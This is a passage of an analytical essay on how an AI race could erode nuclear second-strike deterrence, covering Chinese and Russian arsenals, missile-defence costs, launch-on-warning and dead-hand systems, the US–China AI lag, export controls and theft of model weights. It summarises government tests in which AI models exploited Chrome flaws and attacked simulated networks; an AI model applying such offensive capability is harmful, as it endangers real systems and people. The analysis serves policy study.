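The quickest measures, such as road mesh, decoys and more frequent patrols, are crude and take months at most. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also lists randomisation as an option for the defender. It costs almost nothing, and crews who choose their routes by lot leave no pattern for software to learn. Training is cheap too. China teaches launcher drivers to fire the missile themselves in case the usual crew is dead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' survey *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

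Larger items take years, and recent programmes give some idea of how many.

| Purchase | Recent record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Silo fields | China began 320 silos in March 2020 and had probably loaded more than 100 by late 2025 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Plutonium supply | China began its third civilian reprocessing plant in 2023 and expects to finish in the early 2030s | Kristensen and colleagues |
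| Missile submarines | Britain began its Dreadnought class in 2016; the first boat should enter service in the early 2030s | Kristensen and Korda |
| A submarine for nuclear torpedoes | Russia took a decade to build and launch the *Khabarovsk* | Kristensen and Korda |
| A new heavy missile | Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed | Kristensen and Korda |

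These times are long compared with the threats. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous but still long enough for a rival to add warheads. Whether three years is enough depends on how the rival adds them. If it started with empty desert and took as long as China did to load its first hundred silos, the rule gives roughly 0.5 + 5.75 − 3, or more than three years of exposure. Putting extra warheads on existing missiles would make the exposure much shorter. China appears to have this option, because Kristensen and Korda don't think the missiles in its new silos carry more than one warhead each.

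Warheads need plutonium and enriched uranium. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China's stocks could support about 1,000 warheads by around 2030, but that another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. Better design software wouldn't remove this limit, because people would still have to run the reactors and separate the plutonium.

A state can strengthen its existing submarine force by fitting longer-range missiles, so that the submarines can hit their targets without leaving defended home waters. China's JL-2 missile has a range of about 7,200 kilometres, too short to reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all of its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. The JL-3 fits China's existing submarines, so China did not have to wait for its next class, which appears to be behind schedule.

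Protecting the command links mostly means digging, laying cable and adding spare transmitters. Since early 2025, China has been tunnelling beside what seems to be the headquarters of its Yumen silo field, possibly to store warheads, and it had cut two entrances by March 2026. According to the Pentagon, China also had about five early-warning satellites by early 2025.

Some weaknesses arise within a country's own forces, regardless of what its rival does. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption in China's missile forces had left some silos with lids that wouldn't open properly. That spring, structures covered more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to shelter repair work. The delay in noticing a weakness therefore includes the time a government takes to learn that its own weapons don't work, and subordinates may have good reasons not to tell it.

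### What it costs to cancel a missile

A threatened state must also be able to afford the contest. The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. Pimpale illustrates it with a missile that costs $1 million. If the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one, and the leading state must outspend its rival tenfold to keep up. If AI lowers the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the leading state needs to spend only a tenth as much as its rival, which could ruin itself financially by adding missiles.

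This example requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, from $10 million to $100,000, while Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million and leave neither side with a cost advantage. The launch companies' accounts support a cut of two or three times, which would bring the interceptor to between $3 million and $5 million and leave the cost advantage with the missile.

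The other evidence for large savings is indirect. Pimpale cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. But exposure indicates how much of an industry's work AI might affect, not how far its prices will fall. Pimpale also expects bigger savings in defence than in commercial aerospace, because defence firms pay for more paperwork and for staff with security clearances, while an AI system would need clearing only once. This is plausible, but Pimpale cites no missile or satellite programme that AI has already made cheaper. Meanwhile, America's new land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than first planned. Kristensen and Korda blame unrealistic estimates of what the programme required, which AI might help with, and poor work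 by contractors, which it is harder to see AI fixing.

Interceptors in orbit have a worse problem because, by Pimpale's figures, each additional missile fired from the same place would require 10,000 more of them. Those would cost about $2 billion, even after the hoped-for savings. China's silos stand about three kilometres apart in fields of 90 to 120, so from orbit a whole field is practically one place. Ground-based interceptors don't have this problem, and they would have to stop most of the missiles in a large salvo.

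The threatened state can also stop buying weapons that are no longer worth their price. Suppose interceptors fall to $100,000 each, and the state responds with $10,000 decoys that the shield's sensors can't distinguish from warheads. The cost ratio is again ten to one in the threatened state's favour. If the sensors improve enough to identify nine decoys in ten, the leading state wastes an interceptor on only one in ten, and the ratio falls to one to one. The outcome then depends less on the price of rockets and more on the quality of sensors and disguises, where a lead in AI could matter more.

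A bad ratio is easier to bear with a larger budget. China can probably bear one for some time. It now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a consultancy's report covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Russia has much less money to spare because it is paying for a war in Ukraine.

### China's build-up and Russia's new weapons

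*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching that total would take roughly 95 new warheads a year, compared with about 20 in the latest year. The Pentagon has also reported slower production, and since 2023 its annual reports have left out an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

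China has added launchers faster than warheads. It is building about 350 new silos, including 30 for older liquid-fuelled missiles, and SIPRI estimates that it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Many of the silos may be empty, however. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign that China had loaded missiles into the silos on a large scale, although they accept that it could have done so unseen.

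Russia began with a far larger arsenal, and most of its effort goes into replacing Soviet-era systems. SIPRI puts its usable stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, while US Strategic Command estimates 4,600. It also has several weapons that could get past a missile shield:

- Avangard, a hypersonic glider. Russia says it had equipped two missile regiments with it by the end of 2023.
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia claimed a test flight of 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and the missile is probably still years from service.
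- Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo that the *Khabarovsk* will carry. Russia claimed to have tested it in the same month.

In 2021 China tested the same idea with a weapon that entered orbit, released a glider and came close to its target after travelling about 40,000 kilometres.

These programmes began too early to be preparation for the AI race. China started the silo fields in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Vladimir Putin publicly described Poseidon in 2018. Pressures unrelated to AI can explain both. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American capabilities that threatened China's ability to retaliate might push it to enlarge its forces or adopt launch on warning.

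According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), Chinese military writers similarly argue that if the stronger side undermines the weaker side's second strike, the weaker side must upgrade its forces. Most also argue that China doesn't need to match the American arsenal as long as each country remains vulnerable to the other. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang argues that the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' view of who the main adversary is, and that many in Washington are wrong to think China is rushing to reach parity.

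These writings show how Chinese strategists think, but not why the government ordered the silos, which it has barely acknowledged. Kristensen and colleagues infer a mixture of motives, including surviving a first strike, getting past missile defences, keeping up with other countries' arsenals, and prestige, but they don't list AI. Chinese planners may well have started to worry about AI since then, which would give them another reason to fill the silos, but that is a guess for now.

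### How many Chinese weapons would survive

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's arsenal against a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. It finds that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Yet nobody attacked, and Wu concludes that China has had very low requirements for its deterrent. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) describes China's policy as relying on "first strike uncertainty", which means denying the other side confidence that a disarming strike would work completely. Other states may have to rely on the same kind of doubt if AI weakens their ability to retaliate.

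China's new silos would let more of its missiles survive a first strike than in 2010. It had 18 silos before the expansion and will have 368 when it is complete. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of the silos, a figure chosen only for illustration, on average about one would survive from the old force and about 18 from the new one. With only 100 or so of the new silos loaded, closer to six missiles would survive. The empty silos still help if the attacker can't tell which they are, because it has to aim at all of them.

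China also has mobile launchers hidden in tunnels across large mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues think that no attacker could therefore prevent it from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. This conclusion is more confident than Wu's, and it applies better to a crisis than to a surprise attack, because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues expect that China would have time to bring them together in a crisis. If an attack came without warning, some of the surviving launchers might have no armed missiles. SIPRI estimates that China may have had up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026. For a surprise attack, that number may matter more than the 620, along with how many of the storage sites the attacker can find and destroy.

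China could close this gap quickly by keeping warheads on more of its missiles in peacetime. But Xi Jinping has been purging the officers who would have custody of the warheads, and he may not want to hand the warheads over to them.

### Threats that don't depend on missiles

A threatened state can also use the time to develop new ways of hurting the leading state. Cyberattack is the least drastic, but it makes a poor open threat because, to be believed, the state has to reveal something about what it can break into, and the target can then repair the flaw. The leading state would also have the best AI for finding such flaws first. Hidden access is more useful against the disarming strike, which depends on a lot of software working together on one day. The threatened state would only need the attacker's engineers to be unable to rule out that it had corrupted the targeting system.

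The extreme options threaten everyone. Besides engineered pathogens, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions a very large "salted" bomb, built to produce long-lasting fallout, which a state could set off on its own territory. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that a weaker state could hide a stockpile of warheads somewhere remote and threaten to detonate it all at once. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, and no missile defence could prevent it because the warheads would not be launched.

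Such a threat is believable only from a government that expects to be destroyed anyway. It would do little against a leading state that made one modest demand after another, because no single demand would be worth ending the world to resist. The threat also endangers neutral countries, which would give them a strong reason to help the leading state find the stockpile.

### Hasty and accidental launches

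A government can change its rules for launching nuclear weapons much faster than it can build a submarine. Under the timing rule, a state that expects to be exposed for several years will find these changes the most attractive option, although they are also among the most dangerous.

Launch on warning is the most familiar. The Pentagon believes that China intends to adopt it under the name "early warning counterstrike", and cites China's new satellites and quick-firing silo missiles. Kristensen and colleagues describe a November 2021 exercise in which a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to fire on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the unit may have been a conventional one, and that none of this proves a formal change of posture. They also note that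 Russia and the United States have long been able to launch on warning, and that both insist it is stabilising. Even so, it leaves little time to catch a false alarm like the one in 1980.

Delegating launch authority would protect against an attack on the leadership. Goldstein and Salib point out that, as far as is publicly known, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the United States might give that power to more people, despite the greater risk of an unauthorised launch.

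More countries might also adopt "dead hand" systems, which Goldstein and Salib describe as firing automatically, perhaps unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. With a system that needs this message, a broken radio link would cause a launch, whereas under ordinary controls it would prevent one. If the message were due daily and failed to get through on one day in 100,000, the chance of an unintended launch over ten years would be about 3.6 per cent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous, but think a government might still take them if it were frightened enough of domination by a rival's AI.

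In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways, such as automating its early warning. A less confident state may accept a system that is fast but unreliable. Horowitz expects North Korea, and even Pakistan, to be more tempted to accept such a system than the United States.

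One risk is that people will trust an AI warning system too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. An officer used to relying on a usually excellent AI system might accept such a false alarm. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people did worse at a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than people did without one. Those with the aid missed events that it missed, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. An AI warning system would also have to learn largely from simulations, because there is no data from real nuclear missile attacks.

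Horowitz also gives the opposing case. Armed forces want their weapons to work and want to keep control of them, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test the prediction, and Russia fits it only loosely. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals but has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other country. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense of inferiority in conventional forces, which is different from doubt about its second strike.

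If the prediction is right, some additions to an arsenal could make it safer. Horowitz notes that larger arsenals or better launch vehicles might reduce the need for the more dangerous uses of AI. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and so less likely to overreact.

### Forces that look fit for a first strike

The leading state has to judge its rival's new weapons by what they can do, and some weapons bought for retaliation would also be useful in a first strike. Missiles with several warheads are the standard example. They help to get past missile defenses, but Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Each side then has a reason to fire its silo missiles early in a crisis, before the other side's warheads arrive. Missile submarines are ambiguous too, because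 they can strike quickly from near an enemy's coast.

China's orbital weapon has the same ambiguity. It can approach from directions that early-warning systems weren't designed to watch, which would help it get past a future shield or make a surprise attack on a command centre. The DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, creates a different problem because some crews may be able to switch between nuclear and conventional warheads in the field. China has around 300 launchers for it and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads. In a war over Taiwan, American officers who saw a DF-26 preparing to fire at Guam might not know whether its warhead was nuclear.

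Slow weapons are less alarming in this respect. Burevestnik's claimed test flight took about 15 hours, so it would be useless for destroying missiles before they could launch, though it might still reach a city after the rest of Russia's arsenal was gone. Poseidon is harder to classify. From Russian waters, it would be too slow to be much use in a surprise attack, but Horowitz notes that Russia could in theory leave one near the American coast for years and strike quickly from there.

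## Using the time to build stronger AI, and the position of states that cannot

Decoys, silos and buried cables protect a state against threats it already understands. If AI keeps giving the leading state new ways to attack, the threatened state doesn't have to be ahead, but it needs AI good enough to recognise those threats and help design the next countermeasure. Delaney argues that the size of the gap is what counts, and that no threshold makes the first state to cross it supreme over one that crosses it a week later.

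### What catching up takes

China's main shortage is chips, which developers need both to train models and to run them. Most of the computing power that developers use for research goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases this finding on the stock-market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI.

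Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI development, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.AI combined. OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The comparison leaves out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so it doesn't give the ratio between the United States and China. Z.AI had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

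Comparisons of individual models suggest that a large shortage of chips need not result in a much less capable model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, some 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it labels both estimates speculative. The models came out within three months of each other in 2025. On Epoch's capabilities index, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Qwen3-Max 145.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

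Efficient algorithms explain part of this. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts don't think this is the only reason the gap is narrowing. Z.AI says the new design of its GLM-5.4 lets a model with 750 billion parameters (learned numbers) match models with two or three trillion.

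China is better placed in electricity and people. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China leads in energy infrastructure, AI patents and research publications, while the flow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, but that figure excludes Chinese state spending. Plentiful electricity also makes it easier for China to use domestic chips that need more power for the same work.

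A government can still back the wrong research. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could spend years on other designs and be surprised by a superintelligence that the United States built from language models.

A state that matched the leader's best model would still be at a disadvantage if it had fewer chips to run it on. With a tenth of the chips, it could run only a tenth as many automated engineers. A shortage of chips hurts an attacker more than a defender, because searching every satellite picture of a continent for missile trucks takes far more computing power than designing a better decoy truck.

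### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Such figures are approximate. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, seven and a half months earlier. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range only matches o3-mini, from January 2025, and the top nearly matches Grok 4, from July. The lag for this one model could therefore be anything from about five months to ten.

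Measurements from 2026 disagree in a similar way. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, so this gap is a rough guide to China's position too.

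Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Two of CAISI's nine were held-out ones, which developers can't easily train for. Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own list of 35 benchmarks showed the model beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

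Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in hacking tests run by the British and American governments. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to exploit them. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the attack in one of ten attempts.

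The British institute also found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a plan over many steps.

Four to eight months is a fair summary for mid-2026. The longer end is probably the better guide for military purposes, because a military operation is more like an unfamiliar task with many steps than a public exam. All these tests also compare only released models, so they leave out any stronger system that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

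### What export controls have done

American controls mainly limit the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, limits on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that frontier models require. Chinese chips also depend on unstable and poorly documented software. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and to use domestic ones at a higher cost when they have to.

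Until recently they could also rent Western chips abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, with about three trillion parameters, in November. Better American safeguards against copying had already helped delay the release, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

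Longer intervals between releases matter because a company's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model. Suppose a new Chinese model starts four months behind. If its maker takes six months to replace it, the lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. China as a whole would have a smaller average lag, because its companies release at different times.

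*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a possible lag of up to nine months. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The controls did not prevent China from narrowing the gap in hacking ability between 2025 and mid-2026.

### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

A lag in months shows how far behind a state is only when combined with the speed of progress:

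leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A state six months behind faces a rival twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The table applies the formula to the shortest, average and longest lags that Epoch measured.

| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
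| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times | 16,384 times |

The third row is closest to the present if "capability" means the length of the software tasks a model can complete, which doubles about every four months by scaling01's estimate. The last row shows what might happen if AI took over AI research.

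The formula assumes that the follower makes the same progress as the leader, a fixed time later. With fewer chips, it might progress more slowly. Suppose the leader automates its research and then progresses six times as fast as before. When the follower automates its own research six months later, the leader has made three years' progress at the old pace. If the follower's smaller stock of chips allows only a fourfold speed-up, it needs nine months to make the same progress. Its lag has then grown from six months to nine, and each month of lag represents more progress than it did before automation.

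China might also lag further behind if it had to rely on its own resources. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made up of domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, copying, espionage and the use of American models. They are concerned with whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. A Chinese planner should worry about the opposite case, in which the Americans speed up and share less. Today's lag of a few months is a poor guide to how well China could keep up using the homegrown part alone.

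### From a software lead to a military one

A rival whose AI is 64 times as capable gets less than a 64-fold improvement in its weapons, because many physical systems have steeply diminishing returns. The range of a radar, for instance, grows with the fourth root of its power, so 64 times the power gives it only about 2.8 times the range. Having 64 times as many design ideas may help even less if the first few were already good.

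Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also expects the gains to arrive unevenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to produce proportionate results, and that many advances will take years to become tangible because people must validate discoveries and manufacture goods. On this view, neither side would ever face a rival that was suddenly ahead in everything. The argument is persuasive about manufacturing but weaker about timing, because it assumes that progress will be gradual, which people who expect an explosion in AI research deny.

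Suppose the leading state's AI designs a network for tracking submarines today, and the network takes two years to build, the low end of Pimpale's range. A follower six months behind would have equally capable AI for the last 18 months of construction. It could use that time to design and build jammers and decoys, but not a new submarine. If automated factories could build the network in four months, however, the leader would finish two months before the follower had AI of that quality.

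A follower's protection therefore depends on factories staying slow, but hacking does not require factories. In July, the best American models could turn about half of the Chrome flaws into full control of the target, while Kimi K3 could do this with none of them. A lag of a few months can mean that the leading state has a weapon and the follower does not. The lag would be most dangerous if the targets were systems that warn of an attack or pass on launch orders, because the leading state could use a new ability against them the day it had it.

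### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

China is the only threatened state that can plausibly keep the lag to months on its own. Its companies sell AI worldwide, which pays for some of the research, and their strategy is to spread their models widely. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, and that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

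*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes Russia's position as nearly the reverse, although it gives no data on how far behind Russia is in AI. Russia can still take many measures that don't require frontier AI, such as sending more submarines to sea. It would struggle later if it had to counter new methods of attack every year without the tools its rival had used to invent them.

The smaller nuclear powers differ too much to treat as one group. Britain and France are American allies, so their dependence on American AI is uncomfortable but not an immediate threat to their arsenals. France also has its own developer, Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about the same on Epoch's index in May 2025 as an Anthropic model released in October 2024. India, Pakistan and Israel would need outside help to keep up with a hostile leading state, and their present partners might not offer it.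 North Korea already relies on China for oil and food.

### Borrowed models and borrowed chips

The cheapest help is an open-weight model, which a state can download without anyone's permission and nobody can take back. Such models were recently about four months behind the frontier. Their safeguards may not prevent military use. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

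A state can download Kimi K3 for free but has to supply the hardware to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Even North Korea could probably find 35 chips, but running thousands of copies to redesign a country's nuclear forces would be much harder. So would training a successor if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. They publish now largely for commercial reasons, and might stop if the Chinese government decided that the models had become weapons. The leading state can also download the same model and study its mistakes, such as which kinds of decoy fool it.

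A patron could go further and lend computing power or private models. Russia, for example, could use Chinese data centres to look for flaws in its own command software, simulate American searches for its submarines and design countermeasures faster. This would make a disarming first strike against Russia less certain to succeed. China would benefit too, because the United States would have to keep warheads and interceptors in reserve for Russia during any war with China.

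But Russia would be trusting China with its most sensitive military secrets. To get useful advice on where to hide submarines, it would have to tell the AI how they operate, and a Chinese data centre could record that information. China could also withdraw the service in a crisis, or hide a flaw in a model it supplied. If Russia depended on this help, it might stay safe from an American attack but lose much of its freedom to disagree with Beijing.

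China has reasons to limit how much computing it lends. While its own companies are short of chips, every hour it lends delays a Chinese project. Washington might also respond to large transfers by tightening its controls on China. Perhaps China would most likely give Russia enough to keep the Russian deterrent credible, but not enough to make Russia independent. Smaller states would get less, since their survival matters less to China.

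### Why North Korea can resist richer states

Countries that fall behind in AI and wealth may still be able to refuse demands on the issues they care about most. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side willing to bear more risk wins.

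A simple version of the auction shows why wealth matters so little in it. Let *V* be what a state would lose by giving way and *C* what it would lose in a nuclear war. Standing firm with a probability *r* of war is worthwhile only if *rC* is less than *V*, so the highest risk the state should accept is *V*/*C*. If Kim Jong Un thinks losing power would be as bad as nuclear war, he should accept almost any risk to keep it. If American leaders value removing him only a hundredth as much as the cities they might lose, they should accept at most a 1 per cent risk of war.

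North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States', and its economy is tiny beside either. Fearon observes that before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been nearly helpless without a powerful ally. Yet the United States, with more warheads, soldiers and money, hasn't even been able to make Kim stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that enormous growth from AI wouldn't give a country a meaningful ability to conquer a nuclear-armed one.

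The United States would accept more risk if AI lowered *C*. For example, a missile shield that cut the expected American loss to a tenth would raise the American limit from 1 per cent to 10. Kim would still accept more risk than the United States if his survival were at stake, but not necessarily in a dispute over a missile test.

### Demands too small to fight over

The same auction model shows how a nuclear state can lose territory. When the stakes, *V*, are small, the weaker state shouldn't risk much either. Fearon claims this protection only for vital interests and accepts that AI could help an army seize marginal territory from a nuclear opponent.

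A patient leading state could exploit this by keeping each demand small, a method strategists call salami-slicing. Suppose each concession costs the threatened state 2 per cent of what it has left, while refusing carries a 5 per cent risk of losing everything. Taken one at a time, each concession is the better choice, yet after 35 of them the state has lost half of what it had. Leaders who foresee the whole series should refuse the first demand if they believe that refusing would end the demands.

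*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives Taiwan as an example. The United States could gradually build up overwhelming conventional superiority while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. It could also use deniable, automated attacks on industry and military research to slow China's growth and widen its own lead. A victim that can't prove who caused a factory fire will find it hard to threaten nuclear war over it. Delaney notes that if the United States also adds data centres and lengthens training runs gradually, no single step gives China an obvious reason to act.

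The method is risky for the leading state because nobody knows where the threshold for nuclear use lies. According to the essay, the threshold can depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour, so a leader might tolerate great harm and then react violently to a minor insult. If each of 35 demands had a 1 per cent chance of provoking nuclear war, the combined chance would be about 30 per cent.

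The leading state would want AI that could predict or manipulate its rival's leaders. The essayist expects manipulation to work well on a leader who has no help, but thinks trusted AI advisers could expose it. China is also better off than Russia here because it can build its own advisers, while a Russian president using a Chinese AI adviser would have to wonder whose interests it served.

### Outgrowing everyone else

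A leading state might not need to make demands if its economy became so large that other states no longer mattered. The essay describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their territory with factories that build more factories, while Russia's trade and oil lose their influence, leaving it only its nuclear weapons. It cites the collapse of the Soviet Union, which the cost of the arms race helped cause, as evidence that a state can lose without a military defeat.

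The essay gives no growth rates, so the following is a rough calculation of what it would take for one country to outgrow the world. Suppose the country starts with a quarter of world output, close to the American share today, and grows at 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows at 3 per cent. It would have half of world output in about five years and 90 per cent in about 14. But if the others copied its methods after two years and also grew at 30 per cent, its share would level off at about 35 per cent. Under steady growth, a head start raises a country's share only until the others grow as fast.

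One country can leave all the others behind only if they cannot copy it or if growth keeps accelerating. If output doubles every year, a country's economy will be four times the size of one two years behind it on the same growth path. If output doubles every three months, it will be 256 times the size. No large economy has sustained growth near 30 per cent a year. Factories that could build copies of themselves would still need metals, land and power stations, and at first they would depend on foreign suppliers, who could bargain for a share of the gains or refuse to sell.

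China could probably also use the time to build stronger AI, but Russia might not be able to, so the likelier danger is that the United States and China leave other states behind. North Korea's regime has survived even though the country has been far poorer than its neighbours for decades, which is some evidence that a regime can survive being left behind. Russia has more to lose because its government also wants influence abroad, and wealth matters for influence.

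Great wealth could also weaken deterrence directly. Even if countering a missile costs ten times as much as building one, a state with fifty times its rival's budget can counter every missile the rival builds and keep most of its money. Against a state that rich, North Korea would have to rely less on missiles and more on weapons like the smuggled bombs Fearon discusses.

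## Using the time to steal AI

A state with too few chips or engineers to keep up with its rival may be able to steal the rival's AI, as the Soviet Union stole American designs for the atomic bomb. A stolen model is useful at once but soon falls behind newer ones, while a stolen training method may stay useful for years, but only to a state that can train its own models.

### What there is to steal

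Stealing model weights saves the thief the most work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that the weights combine the results of all the chips, data and research that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The thief needs chips and must know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, though it might be able to work that out from the weights. It doesn't get the maker's staff or plans for the next version, so the copy is as good as the original when stolen but becomes outdated as newer models come out.

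Training methods are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

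Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a state's methods are 16 months behind and it has a tenth of the leading state's chips. A training run that takes the leader one month would take this state 40, because it needs four times as much computing and does it ten times as slowly. Stealing the methods would cut that to ten months. The state could use them for every model it trained afterwards, but it would still need the chips, the data and people able to make the methods work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, until competitors find them or something better, while others might stay valuable for years.

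A chip design is the least useful thing to steal when time is short. A thief without access to TSMC's plants or the Dutch lithography machines they use would have to adapt the design to older equipment and accept a worse chip. It might still learn a good deal from the design, or find flaws in the leader's hardware. Chips stay useful for years, but the leader could have moved on by a generation or two by the time the thief had a factory ready.

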